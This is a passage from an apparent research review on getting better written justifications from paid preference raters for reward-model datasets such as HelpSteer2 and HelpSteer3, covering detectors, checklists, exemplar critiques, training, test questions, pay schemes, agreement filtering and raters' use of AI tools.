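Raters will learn to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms. Purkayastha and colleagues could set theirs to be cautious or thorough. At the cautious setting, it found only 24% of the problems, but 90% of its warnings were correct. At the thorough setting, it found 67% of the problems, but only 42% of its warnings were correct. For a batch with 100 real problems, that means about 3 false alarms at the cautious setting and about 93 at the thorough one.

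They preferred the cautious approach because they wanted reviewers to trust the system, and a preference project should probably do the same. Perfect detection isn't realistic anyway, since trained annotators labeling these problems reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.53. Raters should be able to dismiss a warning with one click. If they keep dismissing the same kind of warning, someone should check whether the detector is wrong.

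Missed problems are harder to notice than false alarms because nobody complains about them. If a green button appears after a vague justification such as "because it is more accurate and helpful", the rater has good reason to think it is finished. A tool that can't detect problems reliably should therefore show the checklist boxes as reminders and let the rater tick them.

Raters can also satisfy the checklist without thinking through their reasons. In the second CritiqueKit experiment, four participants produced 7 of the 79 comments only by selecting suggestions. One of these comments praised the grid layout and then said that icons should be immediately recognizable, without connecting the two points. These students had no financial reason to hurry, but a rater paid for each pair does, and could learn within an hour that adding "because" turns the button green. Projects shouldn't use the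 automatic ticks to set pay or measure quality, and should have people code a sample of the justifications instead.

A checklist may also make raters overlook anything that isn't on it. This is plausible because a checklist directs people's attention, but none of these experiments measured it. HelpSteer3 had no box for flattery, a dull story or a joke that isn't funny. *LegalRewardBench* let annotators decide between two responses that did about equally well on the rubric by considering another clear problem, such as a serious professional error. They could also report faulty criteria in a notes field. But this doesn't cover cases where the response that does better on the rubric also contains the unlisted error.

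A project could test how a checklist affects which faults raters catch by planting faults in responses. Some responses would get a fault on the checklist, such as a false date, and others would get an unlisted one, such as a flattering opening. A random half of the raters would see the checklist. Comparing the two groups would show whether the checklist helps raters catch false dates but makes them miss more flattery, and by how much. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of unlisted faults caught would take nearly 400 ratings in each group, and more if each rater contributed several.

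Even a good prompt may stop working with repetition. Purkayastha and colleagues warn that reviewers could become desensitized to feedback that always has the same style. The successful CritiqueKit experiment lasted about half an hour, while raters might see the same prompts hundreds of times a week. Projects can check for this by hiding the prompts on a random tenth of tasks and comparing the justifications written with and without them every month. If the difference disappears, the prompts are no longer helping.

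A prompt can make a justification less faithful by supplying the reason. "Which statement is inaccurate?" makes the rater look for an error, whereas "Consider mentioning the error about the boiling point" identifies it for them. The feedback should therefore ask questions without proposing wording. Like any model-written reason, it should appear only after the form has saved the rater's choice and first draft.

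## Choosing and showing example critiques

An exemplar critique is a finished comment that a project shows raters as an example to follow. It can settle questions that even careful guidance leaves open. For instance, the instruction "Name the difference that most influenced your choice" doesn't specify whether to point to a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. Justification B, the best of the five about pasta, answers this by example. It picks out one claim about the boiling point, corrects it, and explains what a reader would get wrong as a result. Raters can easily leave out this last step, which connects the feature to the verdict, because the conclusion seems obvious to them.

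Examples also supply vocabulary. One beginner who used CritiqueKit told Ngoon and colleagues that it was good to see "actual wording from a designer's point of view". Kean (2012), who used exemplars with first-year university students, supports the education researcher D. Royce Sadler's view that exemplars convey what quality is in a way that other methods do not. But an example always contains more than the intended lesson, and raters may pick up its stock phrases or the particular fault it mentions.

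### The examples NVIDIA gave its raters

Wang and colleagues published four of the examples from their guidance for HelpSteer2-Preference. Three justify a choice, one for each strength of preference, and vary a lot in quality.

The weakest example concerns a prompt about the benefits of renewable energy, with two short, accurate responses. The sample justification calls Response 1 "better". It says that the responses take slightly different angles and that one "could consider" Response 1 better "given its additional information" about the transition to renewables and its effect on the environment.

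This would teach raters to prefer a response just because it has more information, which contradicts the written rule to penalize irrelevant extra information. The comparison is also partly wrong, because Response 2 mentions the environment too. The phrase "could consider" suggests doubt about the choice, but under the rules, "better" is only for a response that is clearly better. The "slightly better" sample, about photosynthesis, similarly favors the longer response for better "style and formatting" and "additional facts" without identifying any of them.

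The "much better" sample is stronger. The prompt asks for a list of actions that increase oxygen emissions, with items marked by lower-case letters. The justification points out that Response 2 used a capital "D" and got facts about respiration wrong. This example teaches raters to check each instruction in the prompt and cite the one a response broke.

Even this sample could be better. It doesn't identify the false claim that exercise and faster respiration release more oxygen, when they actually use it up. It also describes Response 2 as "not coherent/fluent", which could describe hundreds of responses, and doesn't mention that Response 1 used the right markers. Of the five yes-or-no questions, it would fail the one about comparing both responses.

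The renewable energy sample could be rewritten like this:

> @Response 1 is better than @Response 2. Only @Response 1 mentions public health, explaining that renewables reduce the air and water pollution from extracting and burning fossil fuels. @Response 2 covers emissions and conservation, but someone asking about the benefits would miss a major one.

This version has 49 words, so it would fit even the 50-word limit in the later HelpSteer3 guidance. It also supports the rating, because the 2024 rules treat an incomplete answer as less correct, which rules out "slightly better". But only the person who chose Response 1 could confirm that the health benefits were the deciding reason. A project should have that person write or approve the example, because otherwise it will show raters how to make up a good reason.

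It's hard to tell how much these samples influenced the dataset. All three open with a plain verdict, as most of the raters' justifications did, but raters could have taken that wording from the rating options, which used nearly the same words. None of the samples contains "because", which was common in the raters' own verdicts. Raters also saw examples that weren't published.

### Examples compared with rubrics

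Krause and colleagues ran the experiment closest to preference rating, because they tested examples on people who were writing feedback. They first collected feedback from 176 online reviewers on designs by 52 students, and had instructors, students and crowd workers rate how helpful it was. They then used an algorithm to identify language features, such as specificity and sentiment, that were associated with high ratings, and built a style guide with automatically selected examples of each feature.

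In a second experiment, 50 reviewers wrote feedback with or without the guide, and people found the feedback written with it more helpful. The guide combined a list of features, examples of each and a prompt to revise, so we can't credit the gain to the examples alone. Perceived helpfulness is also a broad measure, since a warmer tone could raise it without improving the reasons.

Experiments in education have tested the effects of examples and criteria separately. In *Mind the gap!*, Lipnevich, McCallen and colleagues (2013) had 100 college students draft a short research proposal, then randomly assigned them a detailed rubric, three exemplars (weak, average and excellent), or both to use in revising it. Two of the researchers graded the drafts out of 30.

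| Materials | Students | First draft | Second draft | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 36 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 1.54 |
| Exemplars | 32 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 1.04 |
| Both | 32 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 1.04 |

The effect size is the gain between drafts divided by the standard deviation of the scores. All three gains are large, but every group received some help, so the table doesn't show how much students would have improved from revising alone. The difference between the groups is less certain. The published p-value is below 0.01, but the reported test statistic (F = 4.0, with 2 and 96 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

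Preference projects nearly always have written guidance, so the most relevant comparison is between the rubric alone and the rubric with exemplars. On the second draft, students with the rubric and exemplars scored 2.3 points lower than students with the rubric alone. Lipnevich and colleagues suspect that the exemplars led students to imitate a good proposal instead of checking their own against the criteria. Yet students preferred the exemplars, and those with only a rubric wished they'd had an exemplar too. Raters' enthusiasm for examples is therefore not evidence that the examples work.

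A larger experiment found the same order. Lipnevich, Panadero and Calistro (2022), in *Unraveling the effects of rubrics and exemplars on student writing performance*, gave 206 ninth- and tenth-grade students a rubric, exemplars, both or neither. The rubric group benefited most, followed closely by the exemplar group and then the group with both, although the results varied across the three measures of performance. After training, the exemplar group improved most at using their materials, so raters may also need training in how to use examples.

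Neither experiment measured feedback on other people's work. Both are still relevant because the students saw examples of the kind of text they had to write, as raters would. The main difference is that the students revised only one or two pieces, while a rater may write hundreds of justifications with the same examples in mind.

### Which examples to choose

**Same task or different task.** Examples seem to help more when they resemble the item being labeled. In *DEXA* (Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers highlighted the participants, treatments and outcomes in sentences from medical trials. All the workers had instructions and a few general examples. For each sentence, some workers also saw three similar ones that experts had already labeled. Individual workers' agreement with experts averaged a kappa of 0.68 with the similar sentences and 0.40 without them.

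Some of that gap may have other causes. The 0.40 comes from an earlier project with a different interface and 403 workers, while only 26 people used the new system. The task also had right answers, so an example that nearly gave the answer away was useful. In preference rating, a rater could copy their reason from an example that close. A project should match examples to the type of prompt, showing a programming example beside a programming pair, but vary the faults they discuss.

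**Whether to include bad examples.** The students in *Mind the gap!* ignored the weak and average proposals, and one asked, "Why waste time on weak ones?" Contrast may work better when the examples are two versions of the same text. *Rules don't change how people write. Contrasts do* (2026), a blog post about a Columbia University paper by Li and colleagues, describes scientists who resisted advice to use personal language in social media posts. They began using it after seeing a warm and a clinical version of the same explanation side by side.

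The equivalent for raters would be two justifications for the same choice. Pasta justifications A ("more accurate and helpful") and B favor the same response, so a rater who reads them together can see what A lacks.

Borderline cases are also worth including. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) found that crowd workers labeled images more accurately after seeing ambiguous examples than after seeing random ones. For the question "Is there a dog in this image?", a dog statue is more instructive than another ordinary dog. Justification C, which favored Response 1 for being shorter, is a borderline case because the two coders disagreed about whether it gave a reason. But its writer also overlooked the false claim about boiling in Response 2, so a project should correct that claim before using the example.

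The same image-labeling experiment gives some support for annotating example critiques. Workers did better with a named category, such as "inanimate objects", than with example images, and adding an image to the category made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that a more representative image, or several, might have avoided this. A short note beside an example justification, such as "quotes the false claim, then says how it would mislead the reader", could help raters apply the lesson to a pair on a different topic.

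Annotations can also draw attention to what people tend to leave out. For *The effect of peer modelling and discussing modelled feedback principles*, a teacher annotated a medical student's paper with model comments that combined evaluations, explanations and suggestions. The teacher included praise because students often forgot it. A project whose raters describe only the losing response could choose examples that explain what the winning response did well.

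Example critiques can be written by experts or taken from raters. Experts can explain faults that most raters would miss, but the HelpSteer2 samples show that official examples aren't always good. Raters' own justifications are more realistic in length and tone, and they come from people who made the choice themselves. Whoever writes the examples, two coders should check every candidate against the five questions before raters see it.

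An example justification should also be so specific to its pair of responses that it would be obviously false if pasted anywhere else. For the first CritiqueKit trial, Ngoon and colleagues left out most comments of more than 25 words, partly because long ones were too specific to a single design. That made sense there because the comments were meant to be reused.

Showing workers more examples doesn't reliably prevent copying. Parmar and colleagues found five language datasets in which the most common pattern in the instruction examples was even more common in what workers wrote. Those five averaged 12 examples, compared with 8.4 across all the datasets. The tasks also differed, so this doesn't show that the extra examples caused the copying. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random sample. Three or four at a time is probably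 enough for a short justification.

### Copied phrases and narrower reasons

Parmar and colleagues also ran a small test of how examples affect variety. They asked ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions for two datasets, with and without the examples.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that used "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Reading questions that used "what is the name" | 8% | 32% |
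| Different patterns among the duration questions | 10 | 4 |
| Different patterns among the reading questions | 9 | 5 |

Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but the changes are large and consistent. "How long" is also a natural way to ask about duration, so all 68% would look like copying if we didn't have the figure without examples for comparison.

The more serious problem in justifications is anchoring, where raters keep looking for the faults that the examples mention. If every example cites a factual error, raters may check facts more carefully but stop noticing when a response leaves half the question unanswered. The random pool makes this easy to test, because some raters will see an example about a factual error and others will see one about an unanswered question. If they rate the same pairs and each group mostly cites the fault from its own example, the examples are influencing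 their reasons. The project should then check whether the two groups also chose different winners.

Reasons can also become narrower across the whole group of raters. One way to measure this is to have coders sort the main reason in each justification into categories, then calculate the chance that two justifications drawn at random give different kinds of reason:

variety = 1 − Σ p²

The variety of justifications is 1 − Σp², where p is the share in each category. Suppose that before annotators see the examples, 40% of their reasons concern facts, 30% completeness, 20% tone and 10% length. The variety is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70. If the shares become 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% afterward, it falls to 0.48. The comparison has to use the same pairs, or at least similar ones, because a batch full of factual errors would lower the variety even without anchoring.

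### A check for copying

A program can measure copied phrases with very little work:

1. Remove the verdict sentence and the response labels from the examples and the justifications.
2. List every run of four consecutive words in the examples.
3. Count the share of justifications that contain at least one of these runs, before and after the examples appear.
4. Keep the examples from a random half of the raters and make the same count for them, in case the prompts or responses have changed.

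Suppose the results are as follows, with 400 justifications behind each figure:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw the examples | 3% | 15% |
| Raters who did not | 3% | 4% |

The share rose by 12 points in one group and 1 point in the other, so the examples account for about 11 points. If each figure comes from 40 raters who wrote ten justifications each, and justifications by the same rater have a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 20 points. A sample of this size is enough to detect copying but not to measure it precisely.

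Some copying is harmless, such as when a rater borrows a useful phrase like "leaves out the". But a rater who borrows "would miss a major benefit" may not have looked for the benefit. Coders should read the matching justifications to check whether the copied words are true of the new pair. They should also read some that don't match, because a program can't detect paraphrase. In the CritiqueKit experiment, a few people never selected a suggestion but still used similar wording.

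If one example accounts for most of the matches, the project can replace it and see whether its phrases become less common. Recent justifications may already contain the copied phrases, so the project should run every candidate replacement through the same program first.

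## Training, checking and paying raters

Guidance, checklists and examples only help raters who are able and willing to use them. Projects therefore test applicants, train the people they accept, check their work and sometimes pay extra for good results. Most of these measures are meant to improve the rating and don't always improve the justification.

### Selecting raters

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how raters qualified for work on NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind, in which they scored single responses. The data company Scale AI gave applicants trial assignments, including a test of their English. Those who qualified took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. About 200 people in the United States worked on the project.

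A 35-question test can identify very weak applicants, but it can't reliably separate good ones from fair ones. Suppose the pass mark is 30. An applicant who would get 80% right in the long run passes 27% of the time, and one who would get 90% right fails 13% of the time. A project can correct some of these mistakes by treating the first few weeks of paid work as a longer test.

Carefully selecting raters also wasn't enough to make the first HelpSteer dataset good for training reward models. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained the same language model on several datasets and compared the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1, compared with 79.1 for Open Assistant, whose raters were volunteers, and 88.8 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters went through much the same screening as HelpSteer's, so selection is unlikely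 to explain the improvement. The newer project collected at least three ratings of each response instead of one, had raters score both responses to a prompt in sequence, and used responses from stronger and more varied models.

Raters also need relevant expertise. HelpSteer2's raters had no coding expertise, so the researchers filtered out prompts that contained code. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues instead recruited raters to suit the prompts. They required a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience in software engineering for coding prompts, and fluency in the language for prompts in other languages.

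Academic publishing offers some support for such requirements. According to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (2023), editors tend to give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistics or epidemiology. HelpSteer3's figures are less informative because its general raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.90, about the same as its science raters (0.89) and coding raters (0.90), and the project had already removed the largest disagreements from all three groups.

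A degree doesn't show that someone can explain a choice. A physicist would catch the mistake about the boiling point in the second pasta answer but might still write only "Response 1 is more accurate". A qualification test should therefore ask applicants to write justifications for about ten pairs, and coders should score these with the five yes-or-no questions. At least one pair should have no real difference between the responses, to identify applicants who invent one.

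### Training improves scores more reliably than comments

Frame-of-reference training, a method from workplace performance reviews, gives raters a shared standard. They learn what each score means, score practice cases, and then see how experts scored the same cases and why. For the pasta answers, a trainee who chose "slightly better" would learn that the guidance calls for "much better" when only one response is correct.

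A simpler kind of training has improved scores in grant review. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) had 75 public health professors score short descriptions of research proposals, with or without a training video. The video increased both agreement between reviewers and the share of scores that matched the true values on the rating scale. It also led reviewers to spend longer reading the criteria, which may partly explain the improvement. Both experienced and novice reviewers improved, which is a reason to train experienced raters too. But the short descriptions had known scores, and full proposals would have left more room for disagreement.

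Attempts to improve written reviews have had less success. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four randomized trials involving 616 reviewers at two medical journals. The journals had tried workshops with editors, self-teaching packages, mentoring, and sending reviewers the editor's rating of their review. Overall, these efforts had no effect on report quality. The result isn't conclusive, because the trials differed considerably, the confidence interval was fairly wide, and all four trials were at high risk of bias from people dropping out.

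The average also combines two kinds of training at the *British Medical Journal* that had different results. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that reviewers who used a self-teaching package found more errors in manuscripts, while those who attended a workshop showed no significant improvement. The package also made reviewers recommend rejection more often, so training in finding faults can change the verdict as well as the comments. None of these gains appeared to last.

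One-on-one help doesn't seem to be an easy solution. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers at another journal with experienced reviewers, who discussed each of the new reviewers' first three reviews with them. The combined analysis covered mentoring along with other methods and still found no overall benefit.

Training improves scores more than comments, possibly because score training has a clear target and trainees can see immediately how far off they were. A good review also needs subject knowledge and time, which a short course can't provide, and editors judge its quality on a broad and fairly noisy scale. Justifications fall between the two, and are more promising to train than journal reviews because they are much shorter and a trainer can say exactly what is missing from "Response 1 is more accurate and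 helpful". However, none of these trials involved people rating AI responses.

A project can test whether its training works by training a random half of its new raters first. It should compare the two groups' agreement with reference ratings and the coded quality of their justifications, both right after the training and a month later. If the training worked at first but its effect faded, short refresher exercises are a cheaper remedy than a longer course.

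### Better measurement or a different preference

Training can also teach raters to use a different rule for choosing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a driving game. Every algorithm that learns from preferences assumes a rule for how people choose, called a preference model. If people use another rule, the algorithm will misinterpret their choices.

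In the game, each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants compared short stretches of driving. For example, suppose two vehicles start 10 squares from the goal and make three moves each:

- Vehicle A drives away from the goal and collects two coins. It has −1 point so far and is 13 moves from the goal, so it can finish with 36.
- Vehicle B drives toward the goal and collects nothing. It has −3 points so far and is 7 moves from the goal, so it can finish with 40.

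A rater who adds up the points so far will prefer A, but one who judges how well the vehicle is being driven will prefer B, because A has wasted 4 points. The first rule is called partial return and the second regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group of ten people to use partial return and another ten to use regret, with worked examples and practice. A third group learned only the game. Each person then compared 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the third group. Their form also had a different question, which may have contributed to this result.

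Following the rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward model. Ratings from the regret group led to near-perfect driving more often than ratings from untrained people, but ratings from the partial return group did comparatively poorly. In a follow-up, participants trained on the driving game and then gave ratings for a new spaceship game. Only the partial return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder regret rule and then a new game tired people out.

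Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the method as changing how people express their preferences without changing what they value. This is convincing for the game, because the researchers had told everyone how many points each outcome was worth. But preference raters bring their own values, and nobody knows the correct score for a story. The researchers also note that the three preference models they studied mostly coincide when a rater compares single responses, so the differences between the models matter more for long conversations or tasks with many steps.

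In ordinary preference rating, teaching raters how to use the scale differs importantly from teaching them what to prioritize. Explaining what "much better" means helps raters report a preference they already have. Teaching them that correctness matters more than tone replaces part of their preference with the developer's. A developer may have good reasons to do this, particularly for safety, but the dataset then records how well people apply a policy, and presenting it as what people like would be misleading.

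A project can measure the effect of training by having the same people rate a few hundred pairs before and after it, and comparing them with an untrained group that also rates the pairs twice. If the trained raters change their preferences mainly where one response contains an error, the training probably helped them notice errors. If they also change their preferences between jokes or stories, they have probably adopted the trainer's taste.

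### Test questions and repeated pairs

Once work begins, projects often mix in hidden test questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good test question looks like the others and has an answer that is certain. They find candidates by selecting the pairs where a reward model is most confident about which response is better. On most of the six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

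They then ran an experiment with 90 people from Prolific to compare these questions with a common survey check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". On the remaining pairs, people who had passed every test question were more accurate than those who had failed at least one. This gap was larger for the realistic questions than for the instructions, which are easy to spot without reading anything else.

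If the reward model used to select test questions favors long responses, some of the pairs it is most confident about will have the longer response as the "correct" answer, and the test will penalize raters who judge more carefully. Liu and colleagues suggest having experts review the candidate questions. The experts should make sure that the longer response loses about as often as it wins.

Test questions need clear answers because disagreement on unclear pairs reveals very little about a rater. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a rater reads some share of the pairs carefully and guesses the rest by flipping a coin. The table applies their formulas to a rater who reads every pair and one who reads only 80%. The last column estimates how many checks a project needs to tell the two raters apart, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

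| Check | Agreement if the rater reads every pair | Agreement if the rater reads 80% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rates the same pair, and careful people split 70/30 | 58% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |
| Expert rates the same pair, and careful people split 95/5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Rater sees the same pair twice, and careful raters change their answer 5% of the time | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
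| Test question with a certain answer | 100% | 90% | about 30 |

Careful people often disagree on unclear pairs, so a lazy rater is hard to spot there. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that, on three real datasets, an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 ratings per rater. This is a best case because it assumes the expert knows how likely people are to prefer each response. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, a company with enough experts to check several hundred of them could have the experts do the rating instead.

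Showing raters the same pair twice requires no expert and doesn't penalize unusual taste. But it can't detect a consistent shortcut, because someone who always picks the longer response, or always picks Response 1, will agree with themselves. Swapping the order of the responses the second time catches raters who always pick Response 1, but not those who always pick the longer response. The two appearances should also be far enough apart that raters don't remember their earlier answer.

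### Bonuses

The same two groups of researchers studied how to tie pay to these checks. The simplest scheme is a fixed wage plus a bonus for passing. A rater who knows roughly where the threshold is can do just enough to pass, and more checks make this easier because the result depends less on luck. Pay can instead rise gradually with the share of checks passed, so that extra care always earns something.

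*How Humans Help LLMs* compares the schemes mathematically by how much the company loses relative to the ideal case, where it could observe each rater's effort directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass-or-fail bonus and 1/n under gradual pay. Going from 25 checks to 100 would therefore cut the loss to about 42% of its former size with the bonus and 25% with gradual pay.

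These figures describe how fast the loss falls as checks increase, so they don't prove that gradual pay is better for any particular project. They also depend on the assumption that raters understand the scheme and adjust their effort to maximize their own benefit. Real raters may respond more to a simple bonus they understand than to a formula. Still, the result is a reason to avoid a single pass mark when a project has enough checks to distinguish several levels of quality.

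### Grading the reason as well as the rating

Test questions usually check only which response the rater chose. Of the five raters who preferred the first pasta answer, one wrote that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains and another objected only to the length of Response 2, yet both would pass. Requiring a correct reason would catch them. It would also make each question more informative, because a rater can guess the winner half the time but is unlikely to guess the decisive error.

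The rater who reads 80% of pairs gets 90% right when questions check only the choice, and has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If the questions also require the right reason, and careful readers always find it, the rater gets 80% right and has less than a 5% chance of passing 14 in a row (0.8¹⁴ = 0.044). Grading reasons would then roughly halve the number of questions needed. Careful readers do miss things, so a project should first try each question on trusted raters and keep only the questions for which nearly all of them give the right reason.

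Grading ordinary justifications is riskier because nobody has a list of correct reasons for them. Raters who lose money for vague writing will look for something easy to defend, and may start to choose whichever response gives them more to write about. For example, a rater could reject a story over a spelling mistake even though they enjoyed it more than the other one. The grader can't detect this, because the justification would be specific and well reasoned but wouldn't reflect what the rater actually preferred.

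A safer policy is to grade ordinary justifications on a few clear failures, such as false statements about the responses, text that supports the other response, and phrases that could describe any pair. Raters should not be penalized for an honest "No clear reason" on a matter of taste. Graders also need to explain what was wrong. In two of the five comparisons in the medical journal trials, reviewers got only a copy of the editor's rating, and the combined results give little reason to think a grade alone is enough.

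A project can measure the side effects of grading justifications by randomly assigning raters to two groups, one graded only on its choices and the other graded on its justifications too. Both groups should rate pairs with planted errors and pairs of jokes or stories. Grading justifications is worthwhile if it helps raters catch more of the errors. If it also changes which jokes or stories raters prefer, the project should use it only for factual prompts.

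### Filtering by agreement

After collecting several ratings of each pair, projects usually discard those that disagree with the rest. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to rate each pair from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. They then filtered the ratings in three steps, which work as follows for a pair rated −3, −1, 2 and 3:

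1. Keep the three ratings closest together. Here these are −1, 2 and 3.
2. Exclude the pair if those three are more than 2 points apart. The gap between −1 and 3 is 4, so this pair is excluded.
3. Otherwise, average the three and round to the nearest whole number. Exclude the pair from training if the result is 0, as it is for −1, −1 and 1.

The second step excluded about 10% of pairs, and the third excluded 22% of the rest. Together, the three steps raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

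HelpSteer2, which used a similar process for scores of single responses, shows why such a rise doesn't mean that raters have become more reliable. Its last step removed responses whose helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, which is closely tied to helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The filter mainly removed the disagreements that kappa was measuring. Earlier changes had raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, but they combined clearer guidance with the removal of outliers and low-agreement raters, so we can't tell how much the guidance helped. The project dropped about half of all its annotations.

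The rule for preferences also has a flaw when five people rate a pair. At least three of them will always favor the same response, and three ratings on the same side of the scale can't be more than 2 points apart. The second step can therefore never exclude a pair with five ratings, even if everyone guessed. With ratings of −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps the last three and records that Response 2 is better. The final label doesn't show that two of the five people thought Response 1 was much better.

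Filtering is most harmful when the outlier is right. Suppose four people rate the pasta answers. One gives −3 and writes justification B, which explains that Response 2 has the boiling point backwards. The other three miss the error and give 1, 1 and 2 because they like the cooking tips. The filter removes the −3, averages the rest to 1.33 and records Response 2 as slightly better, so the reward model learns to prefer the false answer.

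A rater's written justification may also be dropped if their rating differs from the final one. Wang and colleagues prepared a smaller set with one justification per pair, chosen at random from raters whose own rating matched the final one.

A project can use the justifications to rescue such ratings before it filters anything:

1. Find pairs where raters chose different winners.
2. Look for a justification that makes a claim someone can check, such as a false statement, a missed instruction or code that doesn't run.
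3. Give that claim to a checker who hasn't seen the ratings. The checker looks up the fact or runs the code.
4. If the claim is true and would decide the choice under the guidance, have a senior rater set the label. If it's false, discard the rating that relied on it.
5. If nobody made a checkable claim, treat the disagreement as one of taste and apply the usual filter.

The third step should settle the matter by looking up the boiling point rather than by holding another vote. Bad arguments were almost as persuasive as good ones in MicroTalk, so showing B to the other three raters wouldn't be reliable.

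This review need not cost much. The second filtering step in HelpSteer2-Preference excluded roughly 1,000 pairs. Reviewing all of them would cost $100 to $700 at the $0.10 to $0.70 per pair that the Skywork team estimated for its own checks. Reviewing pairs that passed the filter but had an outlier rating removed would add to the cost, and a project could start with those where the outlier was a 3 or a −3.

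Reading the reasons also helps with disagreements that aren't mistakes. HelpSteer2 acknowledges that some differences come from individual preference. If one rater wanted a quick answer and another wanted detail, both ratings are valid, and the project may prefer to keep both instead of choosing one. If the raters understood the prompt differently, the guidance needs another example.

Projects should be just as careful about removing people. HelpSteer2 dropped raters who consistently disagreed with others, but someone who often spots errors that others miss will also have low agreement. Hidden test questions can separate careful raters from unreliable ones, because the careful raters will pass them.

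### Justifications written with AI

Both companies that supplied HelpSteer3's raters took measures to enforce its ban on AI tools. One reason for such a ban is legal. The HelpSteer researchers pointed out that, in 2023, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers from using GPT-4's output to develop competing models. Raters who pasted in such text could have made the dataset risky for other companies to use.

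The larger problem is that the data don't show whether the rater or a model chose the preferred response. A rater may choose a response and ask a model only to write the justification, in which case the rating is still human but the justification may not give the rater's actual reason. Or the rater may paste both responses into the model and accept its choice as well as its justification.

Strict rules on wording, like HelpSteer3's, make AI use more tempting and harder to notice. A rater who worries about losing work over a grammatical mistake has good reason to ask a model for help, and a justification written without AI can still read like a model's if it follows all the rules. Accepting rough notes would reduce the temptation.

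A detector of AI-written text is a poor basis for accusing a rater over a single justification, because 50 words provide very little evidence. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 justifications are AI-written, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 80 AI-written justifications and 45 human ones, so 36% of the flagged justifications would be human-written. It is more useful to look at how often each rater is flagged. Over 100 justifications, this detector would flag an honest rater about 5 times and someone who always used AI about 80 times. An honest rater with an unusually formal style could still be flagged much more often than average, so a high rate should lead to a closer look, not automatic dismissal.

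A better check is to compare a rater's reasons with what models write about the same pairs. The project can have several popular models justify their choices on a set of test pairs, then pick out the pairs where the models make a recognizable mistake, such as citing an error that isn't there. A careful person is unlikely to invent the same error, so repeating the models' mistakes on several pairs is much stronger evidence that a rater is using a model than a formal style is. The project needs to replace the test pairs regularly because newer models will stop making the old mistakes.

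Highlighting the decisive passage and saving the rater's first choice also help here, because they record work that a pasted paragraph doesn't show. A rater can still cheat by copying both the choice and the passage from a model. A reviewer could therefore take a small sample of pairs and ask the raters, soon after they finish, to explain their choices live with both responses in front of them. Someone who read the pasta answers should be able to say what was wrong with Response 2, even if they can't remember what they wrote.

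## How paid raters differ from novice reviewers

Most of the evidence on checklists, adaptive suggestions and example critiques comes from students and first-time reviewers. Like paid raters, these novices read something and write down what is good or bad about it, but they write for different people and under different conditions.

| | Student or first-time reviewer | Paid rater |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the comment | The author of the work | Someone checking quality, a developer, or nobody |
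| Purpose | To help the author improve the work | To record why one response is better |
| Works per comment | One | Usually two |
| Subject knowledge | Some, from a course or their own research | Anything from none to a degree and years of work |
| Repetitions | A few, or a few dozen | A few dozen to many hundreds |
| Pay and time | Course credit, a flat fee or nothing, with loose deadlines | Pay by the hour or task, sometimes with a strict limit |
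| Contact with the author | Often a classmate, or someone who can reply | None, because the author is a model |
| Pull toward politeness | Strong | Weak, but raters have to satisfy whoever checks their work |

Some of these differences make the rater's task harder, and others make it easier. A design student who reads "the header feels heavy" made the header and can ask the reviewer what the comment means. Raters need to be more specific than student reviewers because a developer may read their justifications months later and can't ask about them. But raters have a second response to compare with, while a student reviewing one design has to imagine a better one. Scaffolds that helped students find something to say may therefore help raters less.

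Some experiments, including those on excerpts and on splitting responses into claims, used paid workers from Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Their results apply more easily to paid raters, although most participants did the task for minutes or hours rather than months.

### What novice reviewers lack

In *ReviewFlow*, Sun and Chang (2024) studied how beginners and experts review academic papers. They interviewed ten novices, then watched ten experts with at least five years of reviewing experience write a review of a short paper while thinking aloud.

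The novices said a review took them 6.4 hours on average, compared with 4.75 for the experts. Six of the ten didn't know the field well enough to judge whether a paper was novel. Four were unsure what to look for, and four didn't know how to organize their points. Three wanted someone to check their tone or tell them whether the review met expectations, and one novice worried about being "impolite or harsh".

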